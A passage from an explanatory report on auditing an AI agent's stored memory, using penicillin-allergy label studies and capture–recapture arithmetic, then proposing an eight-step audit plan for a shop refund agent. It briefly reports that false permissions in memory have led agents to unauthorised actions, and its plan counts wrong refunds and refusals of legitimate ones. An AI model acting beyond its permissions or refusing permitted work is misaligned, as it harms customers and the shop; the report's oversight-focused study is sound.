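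Labels returned more often when the nurse had removed them based on the patient's history alone. Monday and colleagues suggest that tested patients may be less likely to keep telling staff they are allergic. By contrast, *Rising to the Challenge* reports that staff at a veterans' hospital wrongly restored only one of 53 labels. The two hospitals may have differed in their patients, their follow-up or how they recorded the result.

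Removing the label affected treatment. At the veterans' hospital, 25 of the 53 patients later received a penicillin-type drug, and in Auckland, prescribing changed significantly after testing.

An agent can often test a fact with less effort, for example by running a stored command in a safe copy of the project. If an entry proves false, the agent should keep a dated entry with the result, such as "A test on 3 November showed that this command no longer works." If it only deletes the false entry, a user or an old log may supply the same claim again.

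### Estimating what two auditors missed

Two auditors can estimate how many errors neither of them found. Suppose Anna finds 40 errors and Ben, searching separately, finds 30, of which 20 are also on Anna's list. Ben found half of Anna's errors. If he found half of all errors, his 30 imply a total of 60:

N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together they found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten remain.

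Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many people have a disease from two incomplete lists. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted formula, which would give 41 × 31 / 21 − 1 ≈ 59.5 here. It also sets out four assumptions: the set of cases is clearly defined, researchers can match cases between lists, the lists are independent, and every case has the same chance of appearing on any given list.

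Auditors who share a memory violate the independence assumption, just as eight copies of a note would if they were counted as eight observations. Suppose the store contains 100 errors, and 40 of them fit so well with everything else in memory that nobody who relies on it would notice them. Anna and Ben both rely on it, so they can find only the other 60. They again find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, and again estimate a total of 60, because the 40 hidden errors don't affect the calculation.

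A shared memory can also make both auditors notice the same errors. If 25 of their findings overlapped instead of 20, the estimate would fall to 48. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this problem in disease counts. The hospital doctors who code a diagnosis for one database often must also report it to another, so the same cases appear in both and the estimate is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because two alone can't show how dependent they are.

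Repeated audits by language models also miss many of the same errors. The three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 each found about half of the 47 outdated statements. If the runs had been independent, they would together have found about 41, but they found 30. All nine runs by the three models together missed 12 statements, whereas independent runs would have been expected to miss fewer than one. Some statements were harder to find. Five could be identified only from the history of changes, and the nine runs together found two of those.

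Adding another model that reads the same files would therefore help less than adding a source outside them, such as the user or a live database.

### An audit plan for one agent

Suppose an agent answers customers and issues refunds for an online shop. Its memory holds 2,000 entries, including 40 permissions. The following plan is untested as a whole. Direct evidence from agents supports some of its parts, and others are inferred from hospital practice.

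1. **At every write**, a program checks whatever code can verify, such as whether an order number exists. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a check of this kind on outdated counts. The agent left wrong counts in all three runs without it and in neither of the two completed runs with it. This is promising but very little data.

2. **Every week**, a person compares all 40 permissions with the shop's written policy. This is inferred from hospital reviews that compare notes with signed orders. Tests on agents have shown that false permissions lead to unauthorised actions, but not that a weekly review prevents them.

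3. **Every month**, an auditor checks 299 random entries against the order system or the raw logs, then looks for 50 logged events in memory to catch omissions. The procedure comes from hospital chart review, while the sample size follows from the arithmetic. At two minutes per entry, the 299 checks take about ten hours. A model could do most of them if a person rechecked some, including entries that the model had passed.

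4. **Before relying on a model as auditor**, the developer plants 20 errors in a copy of the memory and counts how many it finds. Researchers have tested this method on agents' records. Most of the planted errors should be outdated dates and false descriptions, which the Claude models often missed, and the developer should expect a lower score on real errors.

5. **When a customer contacts the shop**, the agent asks her to confirm any stored fact that matters for her request. The surveys of patients suggest that she may notice errors nobody else can see, but they didn't test agents or measure how often such reports are right.

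6. **After a visible failure**, a model searches the logs for the step that caused it, and a person confirms the result before changing anything. The MemTrace experiments tested the search, which pointed to the wrong step more than half the time.

7. **After each correction**, the agent keeps a dated entry with the old value, the new one and the evidence. It looks for the old value again a week later and after three months. This is inferred from the penicillin labels, half of whose returns came within 94 days. The one-week check is a guess, added because an agent may run more sessions in a week than a patient has appointments in a year.

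8. **Every three months, and whenever the model changes**, the developer replays 50 past tasks in a simulated shop with the old memory, the corrected memory and no memory. Each task runs several times, and the developer counts wrong refunds and refusals of legitimate ones. Researchers have tested such comparisons on agents in simulations, though not with this plan. If the corrected memory does no better than the old one, the audit is probably checking the wrong entries.
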